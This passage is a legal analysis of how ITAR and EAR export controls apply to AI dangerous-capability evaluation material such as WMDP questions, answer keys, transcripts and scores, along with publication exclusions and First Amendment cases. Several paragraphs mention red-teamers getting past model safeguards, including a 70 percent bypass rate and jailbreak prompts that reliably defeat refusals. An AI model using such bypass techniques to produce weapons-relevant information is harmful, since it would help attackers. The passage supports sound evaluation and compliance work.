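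### Cyber evaluations

Developers also test whether models can break into computer systems, and the relevant entries, in Category 4, concern "intrusion software". This is, roughly, software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections in order to extract or alter data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. ECCNs 4A005 and 4D004 cover systems and software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software. The CCL does not control intrusion software itself.

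The list may cover a model's explanation of how to develop attack programs but not an attack program that the model writes during a test.

4E001 exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from its controls on intrusion-software technology. BIS defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to the people responsible for conducting or coordinating a fix, or analyzing it with them, for the purpose of resolving it. Reporting a vulnerability found by a model to the maintainer of the affected software fits this definition well. The same write-up is a poor fit if it goes to a second evaluator as evidence of what the model can do, unless that person has a role in the fix.

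License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) permits many of the remaining transfers. It excludes embargoed destinations and restricts many recipients in countries of concern, especially governments. It is also unavailable if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item against a computer system without the system owner's authorization. A British recipient normally does not need ACE, because these entries are controlled for national security reasons and the chart marks the UK only for chemical and biological items.

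### EAR99 and the weapons end-use rules

Even when the Country Chart shows no license requirement, BIS allows export without a license only if none of General Prohibitions Four through Ten applies. General Prohibition Five covers prohibited end uses and end users. It applies to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology, so general laboratory steps can still need a license even though the term "required" excludes them from 1E001.

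Three sections deal with weapons of mass destruction. Section 744.2 covers nuclear explosive activities and certain other nuclear work. Section 744.3 covers specified rockets and unmanned aircraft, including those meant to deliver such weapons. Section 744.4 matters most for biological and chemical evaluations. It requires a license if the exporter knows that an item will be used in the design, development, production, stockpiling or use of chemical or biological weapons, by anyone anywhere in the world. This requirement also applies to exports to Australia Group countries, so a transfer to London that needs no license under the chart still needs one if the exporter knows that the recipient is building such a weapon.

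Whether the end-use sections apply then depends on knowledge, which the EAR define broadly. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, and the government can infer it from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. A lab that sends textbook-level transcripts to a government institute for safety testing has no reason to expect weapons work. It would be in a much weaker position if it sold them to an anonymous buyer who wanted only the answers that graders had marked as accurate, even though no CCL entry covers the transcripts. The end-use sections concern transfers of items, and a companion rule, section 744.6, covers U.S. persons' own activities.

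Even if an exporter doesn't yet have this knowledge, BIS can notify it under each of the three sections that a particular transfer needs a license because of the risk of a prohibited use, which is one basis for an is-informed letter. BIS can also temporarily control a previously unlisted item under the 0Y521 series of ECCNs while it decides whether the item should have a permanent entry or be EAR99. It could use 0E521, the series' number for technology, for a type of evaluation material that no existing entry describes, provided the material met the definition of "technology."

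## Classifying test questions, transcripts and capability findings

Neither the USML nor the CCL has an entry for AI evaluation material, so a lab has to apply the definitions of "technical data" and "technology" to what a reader could learn from each document.

### Test questions

The easiest questions test textbook knowledge. An evaluator might ask which cells respond to a viral infection to confirm that the model has the basic knowledge needed for harder tasks. The ITAR exclude commonly taught principles, and the CCL's technology entries exclude information that is not peculiar to a listed pathogen, so a question from a first-year biology course is uncontrolled. Labels such as "bioweapons evaluation" or "safety" do not change whether material is controlled.

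Proxy questions are closer to the legal line. They test knowledge that tends to go along with hazardous knowledge but leave out the hazardous part. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released a well-known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question covers a precursor, a neighbor or a component of the information the team wanted to keep out, and the legal risk differs among these three types.

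A precursor question asks about work that comes before the dangerous work. The team's example in biology is research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible or virulent, which they treat as a step toward developing new viruses. Questions about this research could still be controlled, because a specific modification to one of the ITAR's twelve listed agents could meet the test in Category XIV. The team's decision to use previously published information probably does more to keep the questions outside export controls than their status as precursors.

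A neighbor question covers a similar subject with a lower hazard. In chemistry, the team collected questions near the boundary of what they considered especially sensitive. The classification of these questions depends on the control lists. Because ECCN 1C350 controls precursors by structure, a chemical that is not listed by name and seems a harmless stand-in for a listed one may still belong to the same listed family.

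A component question covers one piece of a larger capability, such as a cyberweapon's trigger. Dividing a hazard into pieces makes each piece less useful to an attacker. It does less to remove the material from control under the EAR, because "required" technology is by definition only a portion of what a maker needs, and the question could cover that portion.

Other evaluations use unpublished knowledge, because a model may have memorized the literature. Question writers draw on what they have learned in the laboratory, such as why a procedure tends to fail and what an experienced worker would check first. This is close to what export control lawyers mean by "technology", the know-how that a company would normally keep to itself. ECCN 1E001 probably covers know-how that solves a problem specific to a listed pathogen, while general laboratory know-how is usually EAR99. The ITAR apply only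 if a question concerns something on the USML.

### Answer keys and grading guides

A test question can be uncontrolled even if its answer is controlled. For example, a question might describe a culture of a listed bacterium that stops growing at a certain stage and ask for the most likely cause. Anyone who had tried the procedure would already know about the problem. The answer key, however, gives the cause and the remedy, and it may fall under 1E001 if the remedy solves a problem specific to that bacterium.

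Multiple-choice tests are harder to classify because each question already contains the correct answer, alongside several wrong ones. The answer key may be only a column of letters, which is meaningless without the questions. A reader who has only the questions and lacks the relevant knowledge must guess among four options, but with the key, that reader learns which option is correct. A lab should therefore classify the questions and key together. Keeping them in separate files helps only if a foreign grader never receives both.

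Changing a test's format changes where its information is. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark from the research organization FutureHouse, to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Removing the answer options shifts information from the questions to the answer key.

Grading guides for open-ended questions can be the most sensitive documents in the file. A guide may list every step a complete response needs, the mistakes experts expect, and why each one would ruin the work. It is likely to be more thorough than any single answer from a model, and specialists have checked it for accuracy.

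### How the WMDP team reviewed its questions

Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP questions, which academics and technical consultants wrote. To keep sensitive information out, the team first asked experts to flag questions that seemed sensitive under their own models of risk, and dropped every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts examined each question in those fields. Finally, with help from outside lawyers, the team assessed whether the publication complied with U.S. export controls, including the ITAR and the EAR.

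The expert and legal reviews served different purposes. An expert asking whether a question would help an attacker may reject one about a frightening pathogen that is on no control list, yet pass one about a mundane production detail for a listed pathogen. The lawyers had to compare the questions with the lists. The paper does not give their reasoning, and its account of the review mentions no ruling from DDTC or BIS. Other labs can copy the procedure but cannot cite it as a precedent for what counts as controlled.

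The wording of the paper's abstract also varied. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the project, *The WMDP Benchmark*, listed 4,157 questions and stated that the team had closely followed export control laws with guidance from counsel. The paper's abstract at that time mentioned only filtering out "sensitive information prior to public release". In an April 2024 version with 3,668 questions, this became "sensitive & export-controlled information". The abstract that Li and colleagues published in the proceedings of a machine learning conference that July does not mention filtering.

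These changes are weak evidence of what the lawyers found. The announcement shows that the team received legal advice before the abstract mentioned export control, and the team could have removed 489 questions for many reasons. But the April wording is a stronger claim than the paper's description of the review, because eliminating all export-controlled information requires a legal conclusion about every question, while having "assessed" a publication for compliance means only that the team followed a process.

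The review also concerned the publication, so it would not settle the status of drafts that contributors exchanged beforehand, or of 122 biosecurity questions that the team identified as sensitive and kept private.

The team used the private questions to check whether the public ones were a good proxy for them. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on both sets, before and after the researchers trained it to forget hazardous knowledge. This supports using public questions as a proxy for multiple-choice tests of a small model from that period, but it is much weaker evidence about today's models, which can plan and carry out long tasks. Li and colleagues cautioned that a model with a high score might still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

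Ackerman and colleagues object to proxies in biology because the public record differs from one pathogen to another. The plague bacterium, for example, has less published laboratory guidance than *E. coli* but far more history of use as a weapon. A model's ability with a harmless stand-in may therefore reveal little about its ability with the real agent. If they are right, a lab that replaces every listed pathogen with an unlisted one reduces its export control problem but also makes its evaluation less informative.

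### How newer benchmarks restrict their questions

*BioTIER* (July 2026) is a benchmark that limits who receives its prompts, whereas the WMDP team removed its most sensitive questions and published the rest. *BioTIER*'s 542 prompts were all written by hand and fall into three tiers of risk. AI developers can use them to test models before release, but other biosecurity researchers would need further vetting. The public sees a tracker of how often leading models refuse.

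Because *BioTIER* measures refusals, a grader can mark a response without a technical answer key, which is one of the most likely sources of controlled information. A model that fails to refuse may still produce such information. Vetting does not replace an export license, because a trustworthy researcher at a trustworthy British company is still a foreign person.

The prompts in *SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark covering six scientific fields, come only from unclassified, openly available material, but the full set is available only to verified researchers who accept a license. Software does all the grading, so people don't have to read dangerous responses. Fewer people therefore receive them, which leaves fewer occasions for a deemed export.

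*SciHazard* (2026) is fully public, with 2,400 harmful questions and 600 harmless ones for comparison. The hazards come from sources such as the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, federal lists of dangerous pathogens and reports on past attacks. A question is not controlled just because its source is a control list, since the name of a listed chemical is public and does not reveal how to make it. The three "technical bottlenecks" identified for each hazard, which experts checked for scientific validity, deserve more attention. The solution to a real bottleneck is a good candidate for information "peculiarly responsible" for a result, though naming the bottleneck reveals less than solving it.

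Restricting access to evaluation material reduces the chance of misuse, but it can complicate a lab's legal position because the lab may then be unable to rely on the exclusions for public information. Those exclusions have their own conditions, and publishing a file does not make an earlier unauthorized release of it lawful.

### Whether it matters that a machine wrote the text

Unlike test items written by people, transcripts raise the question of whether text that no human wrote can be controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a 2025 article that also presents research by the Law Reform Institute, argues that it clearly can, because both definitions depend on what the information is for. On this reading, a set of missile drawings is technical data whether an engineer drew it, someone photocopied it or a model generated it.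 The danger is also the same, because a reader can build from the drawings without knowing who made them.

The text of the rules supports this view, since neither definition mentions an author. If authorship did matter, a lab could remove export controls from a protocol by asking a model to rewrite it. The Department of Energy already takes a similar view of nuclear weapons information.

Neither DDTC nor BIS has confirmed the argument, and Just Security reported that neither had issued authoritative guidance. In June 2026, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discussed law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that each AI output might be EAR "technology" if it is necessary to develop a regulated item. The essay treats this as a possibility and notes that the Commerce Department's order that month restricting access to two Anthropic models targeted the models and did not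 refer to individual outputs.

Some of the difficulties apply more to public chatbots than to evaluation files. A company running a chatbot does not know what the model will write next, and may not know a user's nationality or location. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that outputs that do not yet exist are at most "potential access", which BIS does not treat as a release. A lab can read an existing transcript and choose who gets it, so the content-based argument is easier to apply to transcripts than to live conversations, although reading several thousand transcripts takes time.

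### The Law Reform Institute's test

The Law Reform Institute tested whether publicly available models from four leading U.S. developers would produce controlled information. It worked with an ITAR expert who had analyzed commodity jurisdiction requests for DDTC. They asked the models plain questions about several USML categories, without trying to bypass safeguards. According to Just Security, every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category.

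The result is somewhat credible because the expert's background is in commodity jurisdiction work, which consists of comparing real items with the USML. The use of plain questions also suggests that an evaluation would produce more, since evaluators deliberately try to overcome refusals. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past safety defenses more than 70 percent of the time. In the pilot by Ackerman and colleagues, the model refused only about 8.1 percent of prompts after the team added techniques to bypass its safeguards.

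The test was a proof of concept, however, and did not measure how often models produce such information. Nobody built anything from the outputs to check their accuracy. The institute has not disclosed which categories it tested, because it does not want to give readers a guide to evading the ITAR. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it tested any biological or chemical category. The article also does not name the models or give the number of questions. "Likely" is the expert's prediction of what DDTC would decide.

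The paper also does not explain how the expert checked whether an answer was in the public domain, which is possible even when the answer describes a defense article in detail. The result is therefore good evidence that models can write text with the right subject and level of detail, but weaker evidence that the text was still controlled after every exclusion was applied.

The institute also advocates new federal guidance. The article by Bloomfield and colleagues has three authors, two of whom hold senior positions at the institute, so the two articles should not count as independent support for each other. The models the institute tested are now at least a year old, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Repeating the test would probably turn up more controlled information, although developers have also been strengthening their safeguards.

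### Does a wrong answer count?

Neither definition mentions accuracy. One could argue that a false instruction is never "required," because following it would not produce the item. The EAR's wording favors this argument, since the controlled portion must be peculiarly responsible for "achieving or exceeding" a listed characteristic, and a method that does not work would not achieve that characteristic.

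But real engineering documents contain mistakes too. An exporter would be unlikely to avoid the ITAR by showing that a set of missile drawings had an error in the design of one valve. Both regimes also control information about development, which includes testing prototypes that do not work. Knowing that an approach fails, and why, can save a weapons program months of work.

The most sensible reading is that the controls exclude a protocol that is wrong throughout but cover a mostly sound one that contains an error. This reading leaves a wide range of cases in between unsettled. Graders in the pilot by Ackerman and colleagues rated accuracy and completeness separately, each from 0 to 10, and neither agency has explained how to treat a response that scores 9 for completeness and 3 for accuracy. Other responses are easy to classify, such as the few in which the model mistook the bacterium *Brucella*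 for Brussels sprouts and wrote about the vegetable. The team removed those before grading.

Labs usually learn whether a response is accurate by showing it to a specialist. If that specialist is a foreign person, the release has already happened by the time the lab finds out. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so an honest belief that the response was wrong would not by itself be a defense. A careful lab would treat technical responses as accurate until someone eligible to see them has checked.

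A specialist grader's corrections need their own review. If one mistake makes a response useless and the grader writes the correct value in the margin, that note may be the only controlled information on the page.

### Does combining public facts create something new?

Many transcripts contain only information that the model could have taken from published sources. People disagree about how to classify an account that a model assembles from ten sources but that appears in none of them. Just Security argues that such a synthesis can be new controlled information, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who described these models as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". Bloomfield and colleagues make the same argument and add that the models need testing because they can go beyond individual sources.

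A model may extrapolate, for example by inferring a working condition for one organism from papers about three others. If no source states that condition, the model has added new information. The exclusions for public information seem unlikely to cover it because nobody has published it, and it will be controlled if it also meets one of the definitions of technical data.

The case for control is weaker when a model only collects and arranges published steps. A defender of the lab could argue that the information is just the steps, which are all public, and that an intelligent reader could put them together in a library. One could reply that a reader who receives the finished sequence has learned something that no source contained. Neither definition mentions compilations, so the question is as unsettled for published steps as it is for general ones.

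A lab can narrow the problem by tracing each passage of a transcript to a public source and setting aside those it finds. It then needs to classify only what remains, which might be a quantity, a substitution or a sentence explaining why one method should come before another. This works best when the model cites real sources, and a failed search does not prove that a passage is new. The novelty ratings that Ackerman and colleagues collected could help the lab choose passages for closer review, since graders scored from 0 to 5 how creative each response was relative to existing knowledge. But the ratings were estimates by specialists working through hundreds of responses, and they cannot replace a search.

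### Do prompts count as well as outputs?

Prompts can be controlled for the same reason as any other text. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American who shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office. They also say that a Canadian lab employee's work on prompts about producing ricin may be subject to the EAR.

Most short prompts contain too little information to qualify as technical data, because a request for instructions does not supply them. Ackerman and colleagues prepared a version of their benchmark that replaces each bacterium's name with a placeholder. Such a template concerns no listed organism until someone fills in the name, and even then it is usually only a request.

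The risk increases with the amount of background in the prompt. An evaluator may paste in a partial protocol and ask what is wrong with it, or give a model a folder of files for a multistep task. In a long conversation, later prompts often repeat or correct the model's earlier answers. The lab should review these prompts and files as it would review the model's outputs. Deleting the model's replies does not make a transcript safe to share if the evaluator's side contains the same information.

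Some prompts are sensitive because they reliably get a model to ignore its safeguards, which could be valuable to an attacker. If such a prompt contains no biology or chemistry, it is information about how to operate a model, not about a pathogen or toxic agent. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a CCL entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but BIS rescinded the rule that May, as the Harvard Law Review essay recounts. Without an entry for the model, such a prompt is probably EAR99 at most, unless BIS has imposed a special restriction.

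### Scores, conclusions and failure analyses

The same reasoning applies to most capability findings. Suppose a model answered 71 percent of 200 virology questions correctly, compared with 40 percent for human experts. Nobody needs either number to grow a virus. The score is information about the model, and since testing is part of developing a product, someone could argue that the score is technology for the model's development, which would normally make it EAR99. A score on an unclassified test is not technical data under the ITAR, because it is not required for work on any defense article.

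General conclusions are much the same. A statement that a model "could help a trained biologist plan a production process" does not contain the plan, though it may be alarming. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model they tested because its low refusal rate might attract people with bad intentions. That is a good security reason to withhold the name, but the name is not technology for producing bacteria.

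Labs already publish findings about material they keep secret. The WMDP team reported a model's accuracy on the 122 private questions without releasing them. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how much biomedical detail models disclose, has a record structure that makes this easier. Each record keeps identifiers, the response's status, labels for what the model disclosed and other harmless data, but leaves out unnecessary operational details. A foreign statistician could use a file of these records to compare models or recalculate the results without reading the answers.

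A finding becomes more sensitive as it gets more specific. "The model solved item 37" reveals no technical information to someone who has never seen item 37, but it may confirm a technical fact for someone who has the question and the model's answer. A statement that the model correctly identified a particular remedy for a particular pathogen is technical, even in a summary for executives.

On this view, most of what McCaslin and colleagues want reports to include is harmless. The number of runs, the margin of error, the level of agreement among graders and the predictions about future models do not describe how to make anything. The example question and response are exceptions because they come straight from the test file. Explanations of what would "rule in" a dangerous capability are also exceptions if they list the technical obstacles the model has to overcome and explain how to do so.

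"Failure analysis" can refer to an analysis of why a model's safeguards failed or of why a protocol the model produced would fail. *SoSBench* warns that publishing an analysis of safety failures could assist adversaries. That kind of analysis explains when and how a model's safeguards broke down, which is again information about the model. An annotated analysis of why the model's protocol would not work is information about the protocol. If a specialist writes that the method would fail at the fourth step and explains how to fix it, the report contains a troubleshooting guide. Bloomfield and colleagues describe evaluation reports as potentially controlled under either regime, and their description is most convincing for reports of this kind.

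### Four specimens

Four invented examples apply the analysis to complete documents. In each, the lab considers sending the document to a British or a Chinese citizen.

A multiple-choice question asks how a vaccine prepares the immune system, and the key gives the correct option. The answer is a commonly taught principle, so it is not technical data under the ITAR. It is not peculiar to a listed pathogen, so 1E001 does not cover it, and it appears in any introductory textbook. The lab can send the question and key to both people.

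**An unpublished troubleshooting item.** A question describes a stalled culture of a natural strain of a listed bacterium. The grading guide gives a remedy that the writer discovered in the laboratory and never published. Nobody has modified the strain or processed it in any way the USML specifies, so the ITAR do not apply. The question is probably EAR99 at most. The guide probably falls under 1E001 if the remedy addresses a peculiarity of the species. In that case, the British recipient needs no license, but the Chinese recipient does. If the remedy is to clean the equipment better, the guide is EAR99 too.

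**A transcript that combines public sources.** A model takes the steps for growing the same natural strain from six published papers and arranges them in order. It also recommends a condition that reconciles two of the papers but appears in neither. The ITAR apply only if the model also proposes a modification that the USML covers. Under the EAR, the lab can probably treat the individual published steps as uncontrolled. The new condition may fall under 1E001 if it is specific to the species and at least roughly correct. It is unsettled whether the sequence as a whole is controlled, so a cautious lab would get a license before sending the transcript to the Chinese recipient.

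A **summary score** is a one-line finding that gives the model's overall percentage on a set of unclassified biology questions. It doesn't describe a defense article or a method of producing a pathogen. Whether it is EAR99 or outside the EAR altogether, neither recipient would normally need a license for an ordinary transfer.

| Specimen | ITAR | EAR | License for a British citizen? | License for a Chinese citizen? |
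|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook item with key | Not technical data | Not controlled | No | No |
| Unpublished troubleshooting item with grading guide | Not technical data if the strain is natural and unprocessed | Question EAR99 at most; guide probably 1E001 if the remedy is specific to the species | No | Yes, for a guide under 1E001 |
| Transcript combining public sources | Not technical data unless it turns to a USML agent | Published steps probably uncontrolled; new condition may be 1E001; sequence unsettled | No | Possibly |
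| Summary score | Not technical data | EAR99 at most | No | Normally no |

The answers for the British citizen depend on the example being a bacterium. For ricin production technology under 1E001, the British citizen would need a license too. All of the "no" answers also assume that the lab has no reason to suspect weapons work.

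## When publication takes material out of control

Both regimes stop controlling information once it is public, because a license requirement for something anyone can buy in a bookstore would protect nothing. Information counts as public only if someone has made it available. It is not enough that the information is harmless or that a clever reader could work it out. The two sets of regulations differ on how it must be made available, which matters a good deal to AI labs because they publish almost everything on websites.

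### The two definitions

eCFR's *Published*, the current text of EAR section 734.7, releases unclassified technology that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section then gives examples of how to do this. They follow the words "such as", so other ways count too.

The ITAR's equivalent is section 120.34, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022). It requires that information be published and generally accessible to the public through one of eight channels. University research is one of them and has its own conditions. Nothing in the wording suggests that the eight are only examples, and the State Department has argued in court that the list is complete.

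| | EAR ("published") | ITAR ("public domain") |
|---|---|---|
| Bookstores and newsstands | Not named, but the general test covers them | Named |
| Subscriptions | Open to anyone who wants one | The same |
| Libraries | Open libraries and "other public collections" | Libraries open to the public, or from which the public can obtain documents |
| Conferences | Open ones anywhere | Open ones in the United States |
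| Patents | A separate exclusion | Named |
| Open websites | Named | Not named |
| Drafts sent to editors, reviewers and co-authors | Covered if the author intends to publish | Not named |
| Government approval | Not a condition | A condition of one channel, public release "in any form" |

Charging for access is not a restriction under either rule, so a journal with an expensive subscription qualifies. A free database does not qualify if it is open only to vetted researchers. In the 2016 final version of *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS explained that copyright is not a restriction under the EAR either and confirmed that university libraries are open to the public.

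Whether a conference talk counts as publication can depend, oddly, on where it is given. An open talk in Vancouver makes its slides "published" under the EAR but doesn't fit any of the ITAR's channels for public release, although the same talk in Seattle would fit one. An invitation-only biosecurity workshop meets neither test, wherever it is held.

Under the EAR, an author may also send a manuscript or a "computer-readable dataset" to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers before publication, provided the author intends to make the information public if the journal accepts it. The ITAR have no such provision, so a foreign reviewer who opens a manuscript containing technical data has received an export, even if the article is published six months later.

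Evaluators could easily misapply the EAR's provision. If a lab plans to publish its methods and scores but withhold the answer key, sending the key to a foreign referee is an ordinary release because the key is not intended for publication.

### Open websites under the ITAR

Export Law Blog, an export lawyer's site, reports that DDTC once refused to treat pictures on the internet as public domain because the rule does not mention the internet. The blog objects that the rule does mention libraries, and that nearly every American library has internet terminals.

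Stagg, P.C., a New York law firm, brought the question to court because it wanted to use examples of technical data on its website and in public talks about the ITAR. The trial court accepted that a library can exist entirely online, but it would not treat the whole internet as a library because anyone can post anything there, including leaked weapons data.

The Second Circuit vacated that judgment in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Judge Leval, 2020). The court did not decide the status of websites, because the firm's complaint mentioned only material from bookstores and libraries.

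Universities have filled the gap with their own guidance. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* treats any website that the public can reach without access controls as public domain. That is a sensible reading of what "public" ought to mean, but State has opposed it in litigation, so a lab that relied on it would take some risk. A curated preprint server at least resembles a library, unlike a company blog. It is safer to find the same information in a book or journal that libraries carry.

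### Whether the government has to approve publication

Only one of the ITAR's eight channels mentions approval. It covers public release in any form "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency". That channel also fits a website most plainly, so a lab that wants certainty before posting technical data has to ask for approval first.

In 2015, the Department of State proposed requiring approval for publication through any channel. The proposal would otherwise have broadened the exclusion for published material by replacing the fixed list with a general test, naming public websites as an example, and covering drafts under review.

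Technical data would have entered the public domain only with approval from the State Department, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, a contracting authority or another official with the power to give it. Anyone who passed on data knowing that it lacked approval would have committed a violation, and the government could have given them that knowledge by sending a notice.

State described the approval requirement as "not new", but Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015) quotes a 1990s court filing that suggests otherwise. The government was defending its encryption rules against the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who argued that nobody could publish anything under the public domain exclusion without permission. The government called this "by far the most un-reasonable interpretation of the provision".

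Thirty commenters criticized the clause in letters to BIS, although BIS's own proposal contained nothing like it. BIS replied that their complaint concerned the ITAR. State never adopted the clause. In 2016, BIS reported that DDTC expected to propose a new definition of "public domain" separately. In *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes*, Stagg (2025), whose firm had brought the lawsuit, described the ten ITAR rules that State planned for the coming year and listed none that would redefine the term.

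The Second Circuit had rejected State's claim that the existing rule already required approval. Leval found that the text unambiguously places published information in the public domain if it is accessible through a listed channel, whether or not any official approved its release, and that State's statement to the contrary "has no effect". An evaluator who copies a passage from a library book into an answer key therefore does not have to check whether State cleared the book. The ruling binds the government in later disputes with the firm, but courts outside New York, Connecticut and Vermont, including those in California, are free to disagree.

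The court also held that gathering public domain facts into one document does not by itself bring them back under control, though changing their technical content does. It did not rule on the State Department's narrower position that an expert can create new technical data by combining public facts to apply them to a defense article. The status of model-written syntheses therefore remains open.

*Stagg* is less helpful on first publication, because the firm wanted only to repeat material already in print. If a lab posted an unpublished transcript about a modified agent on the USML, it would expose technical data to foreign readers before the data had entered the public domain. State regards an internet posting as a release, and the trial court in *Stagg* agreed that posting controlled data is an export even when the intended audience is American.

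The posting itself could therefore be the violation, and a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. The government's old filing in *Bernstein* suggests that an author may publish in a bookstore or at a conference without asking for approval, but the State Department took the opposite view in 2015, so a lab would be unwise to rely on the filing.

### Withheld material under the EAR

The EAR treat first publication in almost the opposite way. For example, a lab would probably need a license to email an unpublished remedy specific to a listed bacterium to a colleague in China. If the lab instead posts the remedy on an open website, the remedy is "published" and the EAR no longer apply to it.

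Commenters pointed this out to BIS before it adopted the current wording. One called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the posting brief, and another warned of intentional abuse. BIS nonetheless confirmed that technology published in one of these ways is not subject to the EAR. A third commenter raised the problem of people posting information that belongs to someone else, and BIS answered that other laws deal with it.

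A lab that withholds a weapons-relevant answer key because it is dangerous has to keep getting licenses for it, since the key is still unpublished. It therefore has more legal work than a lab that carelessly publishes its key, though no responsible lab would publish one to escape a licensing requirement.

The rules exclude published material because controlling information that everyone has is pointless, while controls on a withheld answer key can still keep it from someone who would misuse it. This difference in treatment looks perverse, but the better criticism is that the licensing system makes little allowance for people who withhold material for the same reason the government controls it.

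### The exception for firearm files

Section 734.7(c) keeps certain files for making guns subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS added it because State and Commerce published rules in January 2020 that moved many firearms from the USML to the CCL. The files for making those guns would have moved with them, and without paragraph (c), anyone could then have freed the files from control by posting them.

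Paragraph (c) covers only software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, under four ECCNs. The file must be on the internet in an electronic format, such as the G-code that controls machine tools, and ready to go into a 3D printer or similar equipment. The paragraph does not cover instructions in a printed manual or a web page that explains gunsmithing in ordinary English. The section's only other carve-out is an older one for certain encryption software.

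Section 734.7 has no such exception for chemistry or biology. Paragraph (c) covers files that a machine can carry out, whereas most evaluation material is prose that a person has to understand and follow. A script for a laboratory robot, which a model might write during a multistep task, is more like a gun file, but none of the four firearm ECCNs covers it. BIS could write a similar exception for such scripts, or for protocols about listed pathogens. Until it does, the ordinary test applies to both.

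### How labs share evaluation material

An open benchmark is the easiest case under the EAR. If anyone can download the questions and answers, they are published, and a lab can show them to a Chinese grader without a license. The terms of use still need checking, because a developer may forbid users to repost the questions in order to keep them out of future models' training data. A binding ban on reposting is, on its face, a restriction on further dissemination, so the benchmark could lose its published status. A request not to repost probably would not have that effect. BIS has not addressed either case. Under the ITAR, a download page alone is a doubtful basis for public domain status. This matters only if a question contains technical data, and few questions in a set like WMDP should.

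Material usually loses the exclusion if people must request access to it. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a qualifying website as one with "no access controls". *SoSBench* does not meet that description because it gives its full set only to verified researchers. A form that automatically admits everyone who fills it in is harder to classify, because it is a kind of access control but also resembles a free subscription open to any individual who wants one, which the regulation accepts.

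A fact published in an open journal, however, remains outside export controls when someone copies it into a restricted dataset, because the exclusion applies to the information rather than the file. The lab only has to consider what the dataset adds to the published material.

Material that a lab shares under a confidentiality agreement is unpublished under both regimes, however many people have signed. The agreement does not replace a license, though lawyers outside the field sometimes treat it as a safeguard that makes a transfer acceptable. It may persuade an official to grant a license, but it is also good evidence that the information was not public.

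The system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model, often contains redactions. Posting the card on an open website makes only the visible text "published" under the EAR. A developer that gives the full version to a foreign government institute, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for details too sensitive to print, has to classify the redacted passages as if the public card did not exist.

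It also cannot use the EAR's provision for drafts, because it never intended to publish those passages. Under the ITAR, it is again uncertain whether publication on a website takes material out of control, but scores and general conclusions are not technical data in the first place.

Just Security argues that a single chatbot reply is not public, even though millions of people can use the same chatbot, because the model writes individualized content for one recipient and both exclusions require broad distribution. This seems right for the reply itself. A private letter does not become a publication just because its author would answer anyone who wrote in. If part of the reply repeats something already in print, the exclusions apply to that part. If the user posts the reply on an open website, the EAR treat it as published from then on. There is a separate argument that a widely released model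 is itself published, along with whatever it can produce.

### The First Amendment limit

A rule that requires official permission before someone speaks is a prior restraint, which American courts regard with great suspicion. They normally expect definite standards, a short deadline and prompt review by a judge. Stagg, P.C. (2017) told the Supreme Court that ITAR licensing lacks all three. The State Department can refuse a license for any reason, it faces no meaningful time limit, and courts cannot review its licensing decisions. The Court declined to hear the case. The Second Circuit later dismissed the constitutional claims as moot because it concluded that the firm had never needed a license.

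The argument goes back to the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and State told him he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one. It held that cryptographers express ideas to one another in source code, and that the licensing rules, which Commerce had by then taken over, gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not precedent, though people still quote it. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before any rehearing.

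*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed book chapter containing code but required a license for the programs in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. Because the rules had changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were constitutional.

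The dispute moved from encryption to guns when Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for 3D-printing firearms and the State Department invoked the ITAR. The company sued and sought a preliminary injunction. Davis (2016), writing for the Fifth Circuit, upheld the denial because the public interest in national security outweighed the company's interest. The court reasoned largely that wrongly denying the injunction would keep the company from posting only until it won, while files posted under a wrongly granted injunction would stay online forever. State settled in 2018, so this case did not produce a ruling on the merits either.

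The company's current case concerns a New Jersey law that, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), made it a crime to give anyone other than a licensed gun manufacturer digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, an opinion by Krause (2026), the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge. The court accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not pleaded enough facts to show that its files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026).

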